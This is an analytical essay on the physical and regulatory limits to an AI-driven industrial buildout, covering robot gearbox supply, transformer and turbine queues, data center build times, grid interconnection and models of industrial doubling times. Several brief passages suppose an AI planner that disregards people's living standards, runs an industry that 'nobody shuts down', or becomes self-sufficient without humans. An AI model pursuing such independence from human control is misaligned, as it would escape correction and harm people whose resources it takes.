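One estimate of the factory space the industry would need starts from RoboFab, a US plant that covers 70,000 square feet and aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year. It assumes the plant reaches 60 percent of that target. At the same density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 people, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. Most of the jobs do not require advanced skills, so companies could train the staff during construction.

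Most robot parts are plentiful. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 percent of the cameras the world makes. The shortage is in precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry uses any. The limit for quadrupeds is about 750,000 a year.

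This ceiling can rise as production expands, since reducers, unlike chips, need tolerances of only micrometers and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think it is reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand surged, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Production of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders would then need to expand too, since current supplies of each would cover only 1.25 million humanoids.

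The study does not separate thinking from physical work, so it gives no value for p. It does show that physical limits do not explain most of the two or more years it takes to build a Western factory, because comparable plants in China have taken less than nine months. Whether an AI could match Chinese building speeds elsewhere depends on permits, labor and suppliers as well as planning.

### Power equipment

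Large transformers change the voltage of electricity as it moves between power plants, long-distance lines and the places that use it. A survey by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025 found average lead times of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid. POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, which reports the survey, adds that utilities now compete by ordering both transformers and switchgear (the equipment that switches and protects circuits) early. PwC analysts put the wait for the largest transformers at up to four years, according to pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026).

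Most of the wait for a large transformer is probably time spent in the order queue. BloombergNEF data in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) show that lead times for large transformers have more than doubled since 2019. If the 128-week average lead time grew at that rate, more than 64 weeks of it were added in those few years. The physics of winding copper around a steel core did not change in that time, but US demand for transformers to connect power plants rose by 274 percent.

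Transformer makers have been slow to respond to rising demand. Demand was flat for a decade, leaving factories partly idle and forcing some to close, so companies fear that this will be another short-lived rise. Bruno Melles of Hitachi Energy says the specialized machinery for a transformer factory takes two to four years to arrive. Many transformers need custom designs, and new engineers take time to train. The magnetic steel for the cores is also scarce. Hitachi Energy's new US plant is due to open in 2028.

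Some brokers say there is no real shortage of transformers and blame the way utilities buy them. If they are right, an AI could save a buyer months by searching more widely for suppliers. But brokers have a financial interest in this view, and Wood Mackenzie estimated that US supply of power transformers in 2025 would fall 30 percent short of demand.

The queue for gas turbines, which many data centers want for their own power supply, is longer. GE Vernova, a leading maker, is selling production slots for 2030 and 2031, and several for 2032. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026) reports that the company could be sold out through 2032 by the end of 2027. GE Vernova plans to raise output to 30 gigawatts of turbines a year by 2030. It expects to have installed about 80 percent of the factory machinery needed by the end of 2027, but new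 machines typically take another six to 12 months to reach planned output.

### What better planning could change

The possible gain is easiest to estimate for a custom chip. Ishimaru says that such chips take about three years from concept to shipment. If one of those years is spent reaching a commercial yield, and the other two are design work that an AI could do 100 times faster, the total falls from 36 months to 12.24, a speedup of 2.9. Counting the other two years entirely as design work is generous, because it ignores any wait for a place at the fab. If the fab also reached a good yield in six months, the slow end of Rapidus's target, the total would be 6.24 months and the speedup 5.8.

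Better analysis could help improve yield. If it avoided one round of trial wafers on a 120-day cycle, it would save up to four months, though the fab would still have to run the remaining wafers. Tom's Hardware reports that Rapidus feeds data from each wafer into AI models to improve yield, but the benefit is so far only the company's claim.

Scheduling is a promising use for fast thinking, because a fab has thousands of lots competing for the same machines. The thesis on the Bosch fab confirms that better flow and scheduling can reduce cycle times. TSMC is also adding 3-nanometer capacity by converting some of its existing 5-nanometer equipment. According to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026), its 3-nanometer expansion was reportedly two to three months ahead of market expectations in August. That gain is useful but small compared with shortages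 that last for years.

Redesign can avoid the need for a scarce part. A humanoid with simple grippers needs far fewer small gearboxes than one with dexterous hands, and robotics companies have often used better software to make up for limited hardware. Chip designers can likewise switch from TSMC's packaging to Intel's, and power companies can refurbish old transformers while they wait for new ones. But if several parts are equally scarce, a new design has to use fewer of each. Halving the number of planetary reducers in the study's humanoid would leave the ceiling at 500,000, because the cycloidal reducers would still run out. Halving both would raise it to a million, where a third type, the strain wave reducer, would become the limit.

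Paying more mainly changes which buyers have to wait. US developers now pay a premium for transformer production slots before they have chosen a site, and ASML demands large down payments. Outbidding others may work for a buyer who needs one transformer, but not for a plan that needs a large share of world output. Buyers still have to wait for transformers even though prices have risen by about 80 percent in five years.

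Ordering early costs less than jumping the queue and can keep the wait from delaying a project. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the oil company Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity. An AI with good forecasts could do the same if it had the money and a willing seller. But it could not order anything before it existed, so its first large plan would still face the full wait unless it could take over equipment that others had already ordered.

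Adding capacity takes longest, partly because people take time to decide on it. An AI might speed up a transformer company's decision, which would otherwise take years, by persuading the company that demand will last or by offering a guarantee that removes the risk. The company would then order its factory machinery and wait two to four years for it. Part of that wait is a queue at the machinery supplier, and lead times alone do not show how long the wait would be without the queue.

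## Building and permitting data centers, power plants and factories

A buyer who has secured chips and transformers still needs a building and electricity. Some of the longest waits come before construction begins.

A large project has six main parts, several of which can overlap:

| Part | What it has to wait for | What can go on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Land | A willing seller | Outline design |
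| Permits | A site and an outline design | Grid studies, equipment orders |
| Grid connection | Studies by the grid operator, then any new lines or substations | Almost everything except full-power testing |
| Civil works (groundwork, foundations, building shell) | Land and building permits | Equipment manufacture, detailed design |
| Equipment installation | A floor and a roof | Civil works on the next building |
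| Commissioning | Working equipment and power | Installation in the next building |

### How long data centers take

The best records of data center construction come from Epoch AI, which dates the work from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) follows an eight-building campus that the developer Crusoe built in Texas for OpenAI. Crews began clearing land on 31 May 2024, and the first building was running by about 26 September 2025, almost 16 months later. Epoch estimates that the last two buildings started up around 1 November 2026, 29 months after clearing began.

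Vertical construction began in September 2024, and thousands of people worked on the site around the clock, according to *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, a report by the data center tracker Cleanview. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* says Crusoe finished the first shell within six months of starting on the site. Groundwork and shell therefore took about six months, and fitting out the building took nine or ten. The stages also overlapped. Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering racks of them in June 2025, while interior work was due to continue until September.

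Crusoe did not keep up this pace. It planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but Epoch puts their start in late May, and Cleanview reported in June that they were still not online.

Colossus, the first large data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, in Memphis, Tennessee, is an example of fast construction. xAI says it took 122 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that work started on 24 April 2024 and that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips were in place by 2 September, 131 days later. xAI also says it doubled the number of chips in another 92 days, but Epoch dates the 200,000th chip to mid-February 2025, five and a half months after the first 100,000 were in place.

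When xAI arrived, the site already held an abandoned Electrolux appliance factory of about 750,000 square feet, according to R&D World. It had an initial 15 megawatts (MW) of industrial power, about a tenth of what the first 100,000 chips needed. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* describes how xAI brought in mobile gas generators because utilities had indicated that more grid power would take years. City officials also approved the project with what Fortune (2024) called extreme haste.

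The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that comparable clusters took other builders around 15 months, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Colossus took about a year less than Abilene, and roughly half of that difference was the six months Crusoe spent on groundwork and a shell. Some of the rest may have been waiting for chips, which reached Abilene only in June 2025.

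xAI used the same approach again. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) has land clearing beginning in February 2025, next to an existing building. The site had 239 MW of computing equipment by October and 946 MW by June 2026, less than 16 months after the start.

GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the large sites Epoch tracks took from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Leading companies with almost unlimited budgets are building these sites. For ordinary projects, *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the building shell alone in most US markets.

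The dates are uncertain by weeks or months. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, unless the cooling or power equipment is visibly missing. The first building at Abilene took almost twice as long.

### Power plants and chip fabs

Small gas turbines are the quickest large source of power. Crusoe ordered ten aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted jet engines, for Abilene in December 2024, and the plant looked complete in satellite images from March 2026, 15 months later. The larger and more efficient combined-cycle plants that supply much of the US grid have equipment lead times of up to seven years, according to Cleanview. xAI moved even faster than Crusoe by using turbines on trailers. It had 18 of them in Southaven, Mississippi, in the summer of 2025 and about 59 by mid-May 2026, with a total capacity of roughly 1.3 gigawatts (GW).

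Solar farms usually take a year or two to build once work begins, because crews install thousands of identical panels and can work on many rows at once. Nuclear plants take much longer. Georgia Power's Vogtle 3 reactor took about ten years from the first nuclear concrete in 2013 to commercial operation in 2023, whereas Chinese builders often finish a reactor in five or six.

The time needed to build a fab and start production also varies by country, even for the same company. TSMC broke ground on its Fab 18 in Taiwan in January 2018 and began volume production in the first half of 2020, a little over two years later. Its fab in Nanjing, China, took about two years. Its first Arizona fab took about three and a half, from 2021 to late 2024. When TSMC broke ground in Dresden, Germany, in August 2024, it aimed to start production by the end of 2027.

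Four plants of different sizes and generations are a weak sample, but all of them had access to TSMC's know-how, so much of the difference between them probably comes from local labor, suppliers and permits. TSMC blamed part of the delay in Arizona on a shortage of skilled workers, which a faster designer would not have fixed.

### Waiting for the grid

A new power plant in the US needs an interconnection agreement, a contract that allows it to connect to the transmission system. The grid operator first studies whether the lines can carry the extra power and who should pay for upgrades. The median time from interconnection request to signed agreement was well over three years in 2025, and the time to commercial operation was more than five years in the regions with data, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of a July 2026 update from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.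 BCG's *Mind the Queue* cites earlier figures from the laboratory showing that projects built in 2000–2007 took less than two years from request to operation, while those built in 2018–2023 took more than four.

Most of this increase comes from waiting in a queue. At the end of 2025, developers had 2,061 GW of generation and storage in the queue, and many of those projects will never be built. Only 13 percent of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020 was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent. A withdrawal can force the operator to redo the studies of other projects. The five-year figure describes only the minority of projects that were completed.

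Reform can shorten the wait for a grid connection without new technology. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, has changed its process and expects to issue interconnection agreements in one to two years, according to its *Interconnection Reform Progress Fact Sheet*.

Texas has long connected power plants faster, and *ERCOT outperformed on interconnection in 2024 likely due to connect and manage* (pv magazine, 2026) gives a likely reason. Under "connect and manage", a plant can connect before the network has room for all its output, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, tells it to produce less when the lines are full.

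Data centers wait in a separate queue from power plants because they take power from the grid instead of supplying it. Lovely cites the property firm JLL's estimate that the wait averages four years nationally. In Northern Virginia, it grew from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview. If a developer can build a data center's shell in two years but has to wait four for power, finishing the shell sooner doesn't bring the data center online any earlier.

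### Environmental review and emergency rules

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), US federal agencies must consider a project's environmental effects before they approve or fund it. The longest form of review is an environmental impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements. The median time from the formal notice to the final statement was 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 and 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. Agencies then took a median of another 2.8 months to sign a decision.

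About 99 percent of NEPA reviews take a shorter route than the one these figures describe. One set of environmental assessments, the intermediate form of review, averaged 9.6 months. Many private projects need no federal review at all. The investment firm MMCG Invest reports that the on-site generators at Abilene needed only an air emissions registration, and Cleanview found that Texas approved Crusoe's application for a 360 MW gas plant in six days. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favors strong regulation, concludes from its own review that environmental studies are rarely the main cause of a project's delay. The council's data cannot confirm or refute this, since they include periods when work stopped because of funding, lawsuits or a change of plan.

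The range of durations shows that little of the time is physically necessary. Agencies completed 118 of the environmental impact statements within a year, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years. A 2023 law set a two-year deadline, which agencies can extend.

In April 2025, the US Department of the Interior went much further, announcing procedures to finish environmental assessments in about 14 days and full impact statements in about 28. It cited the national energy emergency that President Trump had declared in January. The procedures covered fossil fuels, uranium, geothermal energy, hydropower and critical minerals, but not wind or solar power. The department approved the first project, a uranium mine in Utah, after an 11-day review.

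Cutting the median from 26 months in 2024 to 28 days would be a 28-fold speedup. Officials chose the 28-day deadline, and it did not depend on anyone thinking faster. AI could help an agency meet such a deadline by drafting documents and sorting public comments, but it could not have set the deadline. A quick approval also does not protect a project from a later lawsuit or speed up construction.

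### Avoiding the queue

A developer who generates power on site can start without a grid connection. This can be a large advantage, as Colossus showed, but it can also carry large risks. Epoch suggests that xAI may have put its turbines across the state line from Memphis, in Mississippi, to get faster approval. Mississippi's environmental regulator treats the trailer-mounted turbines as exempt from permits for up to a year. In April 2026, civil rights and environmental groups sued, arguing that xAI was running the turbines illegally, and in May they asked a court to shut the turbines down. xAI replied that its data centers could not currently function without them.

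Officials elsewhere have stopped such plans. New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline for another OpenAI site in March 2026, and a developer in New Jersey repeatedly failed to get an air permit for engines to power a Microsoft data center.

On-site power has not always been faster. Amazon began a data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, about when Crusoe began the one at Abilene, and used grid power. Cleanview's satellite analysis found that the Indiana site passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth of that. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its sites at $19.2 billion per GW, including the gas plants but not the chips, compared with $9–11 billion for a typical building without its own power plant.

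Abilene also had some help from the grid, since a 200 MW substation built in 2022 and expanded in 2024 was large enough for the first two buildings. A new 1 GW substation for the rest of the campus still looked unfinished in January 2026. Colossus and the first phase at Abilene therefore owed some of their speed to infrastructure that others had already built, and the supply of empty factories and spare substations is limited. OpenAI is reusing a former Foxconn plant with a connected substation in Lordstown, Ohio, but the town has since banned future data centers, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

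### The Texas pause

Rules can also suddenly lengthen a wait. In June 2026, Texas regulators approved a faster process for connecting large electricity users. ERCOT would study a first group of requests, called Batch Zero, together rather than separately. The resulting transmission plan is due in fall 2027, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026).

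On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the connection process and said none could move forward until the audit was complete. Requests to connect had reached 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and about 90 percent came from data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, paused Batch Zero and approvals to switch on data centers of 75 MW or more.

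The pause has wide exceptions. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists data centers under construction that already had approval to connect, those that generate their own power off the grid, and those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's territory. Two more buildings at Abilene were running by 10 September, five weeks into the pause.

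Data centers that planned to generate power on site could still be delayed, however. On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers, and new gas turbines generally need an air permit. The agency resumed issuing permits eight weeks later, on 16 November, as National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports, but there was no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners planned to discuss them a week later.

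An AI could fill in the audit forms within minutes, and ERCOT has said it is looking for technology to process the answers more efficiently. But applicants would still have to wait for the governor and the commissioners. The audit may eventually shorten the queue, because many requests are speculative. In September, ERCOT provisionally excluded 373 projects, with a total demand of 302 GW, from Batch Zero.

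### What physics requires

Physical constraints set a minimum time for some construction steps. Fresh concrete gains strength over days and weeks, and engineers usually specify the strength it must reach after 28 days, although crews can often build on it sooner. A crane lifts one load at a time, and the frame has to stand before the roof goes on. More cranes help until they get in each other's way. During commissioning, engineers run the power and cooling systems under load, and some faults take weeks or a change of season to appear. The Abilene site went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

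A large new data center would take 10 or 11 months if a builder combined the six months that Crusoe spent on groundwork and a shell in Abilene with the four months or so that xAI needed to fit out an existing factory in Memphis. This assumes that the equipment is ready, the permits are in hand, and the Abilene building could have been fitted out as fast as the Memphis one. The true minimum must be lower, since neither company worked as fast as physics allows.

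Queues and rules therefore account for most of the difference between these 10 or 11 months and the four or five years that many US projects take. A nuclear plant or a leading-edge fab has a longer minimum build time, because crews have to do more steps in order and test each one.

### The share of design and paperwork

No public dataset separates time spent thinking from time spent waiting in construction projects, so any estimate of p depends on assumptions. Epoch's records start when crews clear the land, so they omit earlier design and negotiation.

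A new data center with power already nearby might take 16 months to build, like the first building at Abilene. If design and permit applications add four months before work can start, they make up 20 percent of the 20-month project.

Paperwork takes up a much larger share of the time for a power plant in the US grid queue, roughly 60 percent. More than three of the five-plus years pass before the developer signs an interconnection agreement. This ratio is crude because the two figures are medians for different groups of projects. The developer's own work on applications and negotiations might take only six of those 60 months. The grid operator does the studies, and the project spends much of the remaining time waiting its turn.

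| Project | Months at human speed | Accelerable share p | Months at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data center with power nearby | 20 | 20% | 16.0 |
| Power plant, only the developer uses AI | 60 | 10% | 54.1 |
| Power plant, the grid operator uses AI too | 60 | 60% | 24.4 |

The last row overstates the time spent thinking, because it counts every day before the agreement, including periods when the operator is waiting for deposits or for other developers to drop out. A reasonable estimate is that design and paperwork take a fifth to three-fifths of the time on a large US project. A developer thinking 100 times faster could, on its own, cut the project's total time by a tenth to a fifth. Either end of both ranges could be wrong by a factor of two, and the shares would be different in a country with shorter queues.

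The choice of site can save more time than faster design. In the first row, instant design would save only four months. Using an empty factory would save about six months, the time Crusoe needed for its groundwork and first shell.

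## How fast an AI-run industry could grow

When machines help build more machines, waits for parts and buildings also limit how fast the stock of machines can grow. If a fleet of robots can build a second fleet in a year, two fleets will be at work the next year and four the year after. If a plan needs a very large industry, this doubling time matters more than the lead time of any single part.

### From delays to doubling times

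Suppose robot makers produce 200,000 humanoids a year, the rate Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027, and a plan requires 10 million a year. Output would have to grow 50-fold, or 5.6 doublings. That takes 5.6 years if output doubles every year and 2.8 years if it doubles every six months. A nine-month delay before the first new factory opens adds nine months in either case, but lengthening the doubling time from six months to a year adds 2.8 years. Raising the target a hundredfold, to a billion robots a year, adds only 6.6 doublings.

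Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, gives a simple model of how delays affect growth in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of technical essays. Let r be the value of the new machines that a stock of machines makes in a year, divided by the value of the stock itself. Let τ be the delay, in years, before a new machine starts work. If every new machine goes into making more machines, the stock grows at a yearly rate g, where

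g = r × e^(−gτ)

Without a delay, g equals r. With one, the machines that start work today came from the smaller stock that existed τ years ago, and the faster the growth, the smaller that stock was. The doubling time is 0.69/g, which gives these values in months:

| Delay before new machines start work | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 months | 11.8 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
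| 12 months | 14.7 | 9.8 | 4.8 |
| 24 months | 19.5 | 13.8 | 7.5 |

With a 12-month delay, machines that are ten times as productive double their number only about three times as fast. The gains from higher productivity shrink quickly, but the speedup has no fixed ceiling like the one in Amdahl's law, because more productive machines can start more projects before the first ones finish.

Binder sets the average delay in this model at about half the construction time, because the first concrete in a factory sits idle for that whole time and the last machine for hardly any of it.

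### From coached workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the growth of an AI-run industry into three stages. In the first stage, people do the physical work under AI direction. In the second, robots replace them, and the third relies on machines built on a molecular scale.

**AI-directed human labor.** Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems would advise each of them in real time while planning the work of whole factories. This needs no new robots, so it could start as soon as AI can advise and plan well enough, although regulation and workers' reluctance might slow it. Davidson and Hadshar expect individual workers to become about twice as productive and better organization to make firms about three times as productive. The number of manual workers could also double as people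 leave desk jobs. Multiplying these gains gives 12, which they round to "about 10X", and they argue that output could rise this much within a few years.

This estimate is probably too high. Doubling the manual workforce would require recruiting as many people as already do manual work. The threefold gain for firms comes from comparing the best with the average, and the best firms may owe part of their lead to better workers, a gain the estimate already includes. Binder uses a much smaller gain. In US government data, a plant more productive than 90 percent of its industry makes roughly 50 percent more per unit of input than the average plant, and he attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could improve, such as management. A tenfold rise in output would also need far more steel and electricity, which coaching alone doesn't supply. Still, even a twofold gain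 would be valuable to a planner because it could come before any new factory opens.

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that robots and the factories that make them could initially double in about a year with today's physical technology and abundant AI labor.

The first compares the value of US factories and their equipment with what they produce. Manufacturing capital is worth about as much as the value the sector adds in two years, so if factories produced only new factories and machines, they could replace themselves in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar note that this leaves out the cost of labor and the time it takes to build a complex factory. But automated plants could run day and night, and better management might cut the time by a factor of two to four, so they estimate a year or less. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed gain from better management. It also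 counts consumer goods, such as breakfast cereal, as equivalent to machine tools of the same dollar value.

The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so if it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price is based on spreading the factory's cost over perhaps 10 years. If new factories had to pay for themselves in two years, their share of the price would be five times as high. Even if the factory made up the whole price, the robot would then cost $500,000 and earn $480,000 in those two years, so a two-year doubling looks affordable. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to about a year because AI would replace the human thinking that may account for half the cost of a robot today. They rightly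 put less weight on this method, since wages for manual work would probably fall once millions of robots were competing for it.

They call the piece a "rough research note", and its appendix ends with an estimate of a few years, not one, for the initial doubling time. At three years per doubling, going from 200,000 robots a year to 10 million would take 17 years. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, although solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years.

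Robots should get cheaper as companies make more of them, which would speed up growth. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each, the example takes 4.3 years instead of the 5.6 it would take at a constant pace. Reaching a billion robots a year would take 5.6 years instead of 12.3, but the tenth, eleventh and twelfth doublings would have to take about six weeks each. If new machines took three months to start work, the existing ones would have to produce output worth as much as themselves every 16 days to keep up that pace.

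Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the eventual limit on growth. Fruit flies can double in number within days in ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks, so they suggest that machines might one day double in days or weeks. These animals show that something with a brain can reproduce that fast. They are weaker evidence about how fast an industry could double, because rats eat food that other organisms have made, while an industry has to smelt steel and manufacture chips.

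### What the input-output tables imply

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, August 2026) presents the main results of Binder's series for general readers. He assumes that AI can do all human work but that production methods stay the same. He uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, and tables of the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the input-output method in the 1930s. The latest detailed US input-output tables cover 402 industries in 2017. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.

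Suppose a single industry owns $80 of equipment and makes $100 of goods a year. It uses $40 of those goods as materials and $4 to replace worn-out machines. If it turns the remaining $56 into new equipment, its capital grows at 70 percent a year and doubles in about 12 months. Binder's calculation applies the same reasoning to hundreds of industries at once, with each growing in proportion to what the others need from it.

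Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces old equipment. Extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them. Robots would remove that limit cheaply. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

The first part of Binder's series adds the costs one by one. The doubling times below assume that factories run day and night except during maintenance.

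| Assumption added at each step | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|
| Free labor | 9.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 10.5 |
| Twice as much capital needed for mining and fuel | 12 |
| Delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 14 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 26 |

The first two rows show that making all labor free, including every hour of thought, shortens the doubling time by less than a month. So once AI can do the work at a reasonable cost, raising its speed factor from 100 to 10,000 would hardly affect growth unless the extra thinking led to better methods or shorter delays.

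The last row depends on how much the owners of the machines consume. In his essay, Binder estimates that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. Competition between countries might push reinvestment higher, as might an AI with no interest in consumer goods.

Even with average delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, this kind of economy would still double in 18 months. Energy could be a bigger problem. Binder thinks such growth would use up cheap oil after the economy had grown severalfold, and that switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

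The third part of the series covers faster methods that use existing or older technology. Automated industry needs no offices, and its machines need not last 30 years if they will soon be a tiny part of the total stock. Where robots are cheap, the design of a 1947 steel mill, which used more workers and less equipment, may be better than a modern one. Binder's central estimate with such changes is a doubling time of four to eight months.

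He reaches that figure by leaving out two of the four kinds of delay. The calculation assumes that regulation takes no time, and it excludes order backlogs for turbines and transformers because they are queues, not production time. It counts only physical steps, such as waiting for concrete to harden and raising fab yields, at the fastest speeds anyone has demonstrated. Leaving out queues is reasonable in an economy where all industries expand together, but much less so at the start, when a buyer has to wait behind the orders already placed in 2026. The four-to-eight-month figure is therefore a poor guide to an AI's first few years.

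Better technology could raise the limit again, but every energy source has an energy payback time, the time it takes to produce the energy needed to build it. Binder's example is a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so its payback time is 10 days. An economy that relied on such panels could not double in less than about a week, even if nothing else limited its growth.

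### The slow start

A maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already produces the mix of goods needed for that growth. Machinery is 1.1 percent of US output today but would be about 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and construction would rise from about 5 percent to 20 percent. The second part of the series models the shift to this mix while keeping household consumption at or above today's level.

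Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important sectors to double because they are already large and need a lot of equipment to expand. With factories running day and night and no construction delays, utilities double in 2.4 years. Realistic construction delays and savings rates raise this to four or five years, and cautious assumptions (a one-year delay and 30 percent of output saved) raise it to almost seven. The second doubling is quicker. With half of output saved and a six-month delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

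The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year in the version without delays. Binder finds this broadly consistent with Epoch AI's estimates for humanoids, with some allowance for the time needed to open the first robot factories.

A planner that controlled only a small part of the economy would take longer, but perhaps not as much longer as its size suggests. In a simpler calculation, investors put 13 percent of national output each year into a separate, fully automated industry, and total output doubles in about five years. With only 0.1 percent, doubling takes about 12 years. The difference is this small because most of the growth comes from the machines themselves. This assumes that the small industry can buy whatever it needs from everyone else and that nobody shuts it down.

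Some people expect a much faster start. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes superintelligent AI systems creating a robot economy in months. They would convert car factories to make robots, and might coach unskilled workers through the job in the meantime. But converting the factories would take months, and the shortage of gearboxes would limit humanoid production well before all the factories were at full capacity. Kokotajlo's approach could make the first year much more productive, but the electricity supply would still need several years to double.

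In Binder's model, dismantling existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most. Most of what could be taken is either in use or, like housing, of little help in building factories. An AI that did not care about people's living standards could take more of the equipment in use, but housing would still be of little help.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

Binder argues that if robots can do 19 out of 20 tasks, the people freed from that work could all move to the remaining tasks, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. That is 4.3 doublings, and he expects AI to have found a way to automate those tasks too by then.

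The arithmetic is right if anyone can do the remaining work wherever it comes up, but it works less well if the work needs a rare skill. If only 10,000 people can repair a certain machine, a million former office workers can't help until some of them learn how. Moving workers also doesn't help an AI trying to operate without people, because one task in 20 would still depend on them.

A reader of Binder's first part argued that advanced chip production could hold back growth within the first few doublings because of its long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that building more chip factories can make up for longer lead times, though he said he had not looked into it in detail. But a part can be a small share of total cost and still be hard to replace. At the rate ASML plans to expand, its capacity for lithography machines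 would double only every 2.6 years, so the reader is more likely to be right about the early years. Another commenter suggested using older types of chip, which would ease the shortage if AI systems could run on them at an acceptable cost.

Binder thinks regulation and slow adoption can delay this growth but probably not stop it, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbors. His evidence for this is weaker than his evidence about production. An Effective Altruism Forum member who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show such growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

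### When AI could do without people

Binder's growth rates apply once robots can do all physical work. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026) is a debate between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee about how soon that might happen. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Lee writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. They discuss *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems with enough robots, mines, power plants and chip factories to maintain and expand themselves if every human died.

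Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. In January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that it might happen within five years. Lee puts the chance that it happens within 20 years at less than 10 percent. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

**Hands.** Cotra and Lee disagree about why today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra leans toward blaming their software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind. A human hand has many touch sensors, and picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. Binder gives some evidence for Cotra's view, pointing out that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses that have no sense of touch. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if someone redesigned the equipment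 around them.

**Repair.** A robot that breaks down after a week can't replace a worker who lasts for decades. Lee gives the example of Starship, a company whose simple delivery robots seemed ready six years ago to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not common, perhaps because they are expensive to maintain. Breakdowns also slow growth directly. A fleet that would otherwise double in a year would shrink if its robots lasted less than about 17 months on average.

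Judging by Binder's model, this would slow growth rather than prevent it, since robots make up only a small part of what a growing industry has to build. If robots wore out ten times as fast, the effect would be roughly the same as if they cost ten times as much. In his calculation, raising the costs of both robots and computing tenfold lengthens the doubling time from 10.5 months to 18. But this assumes robots can do the repairs.

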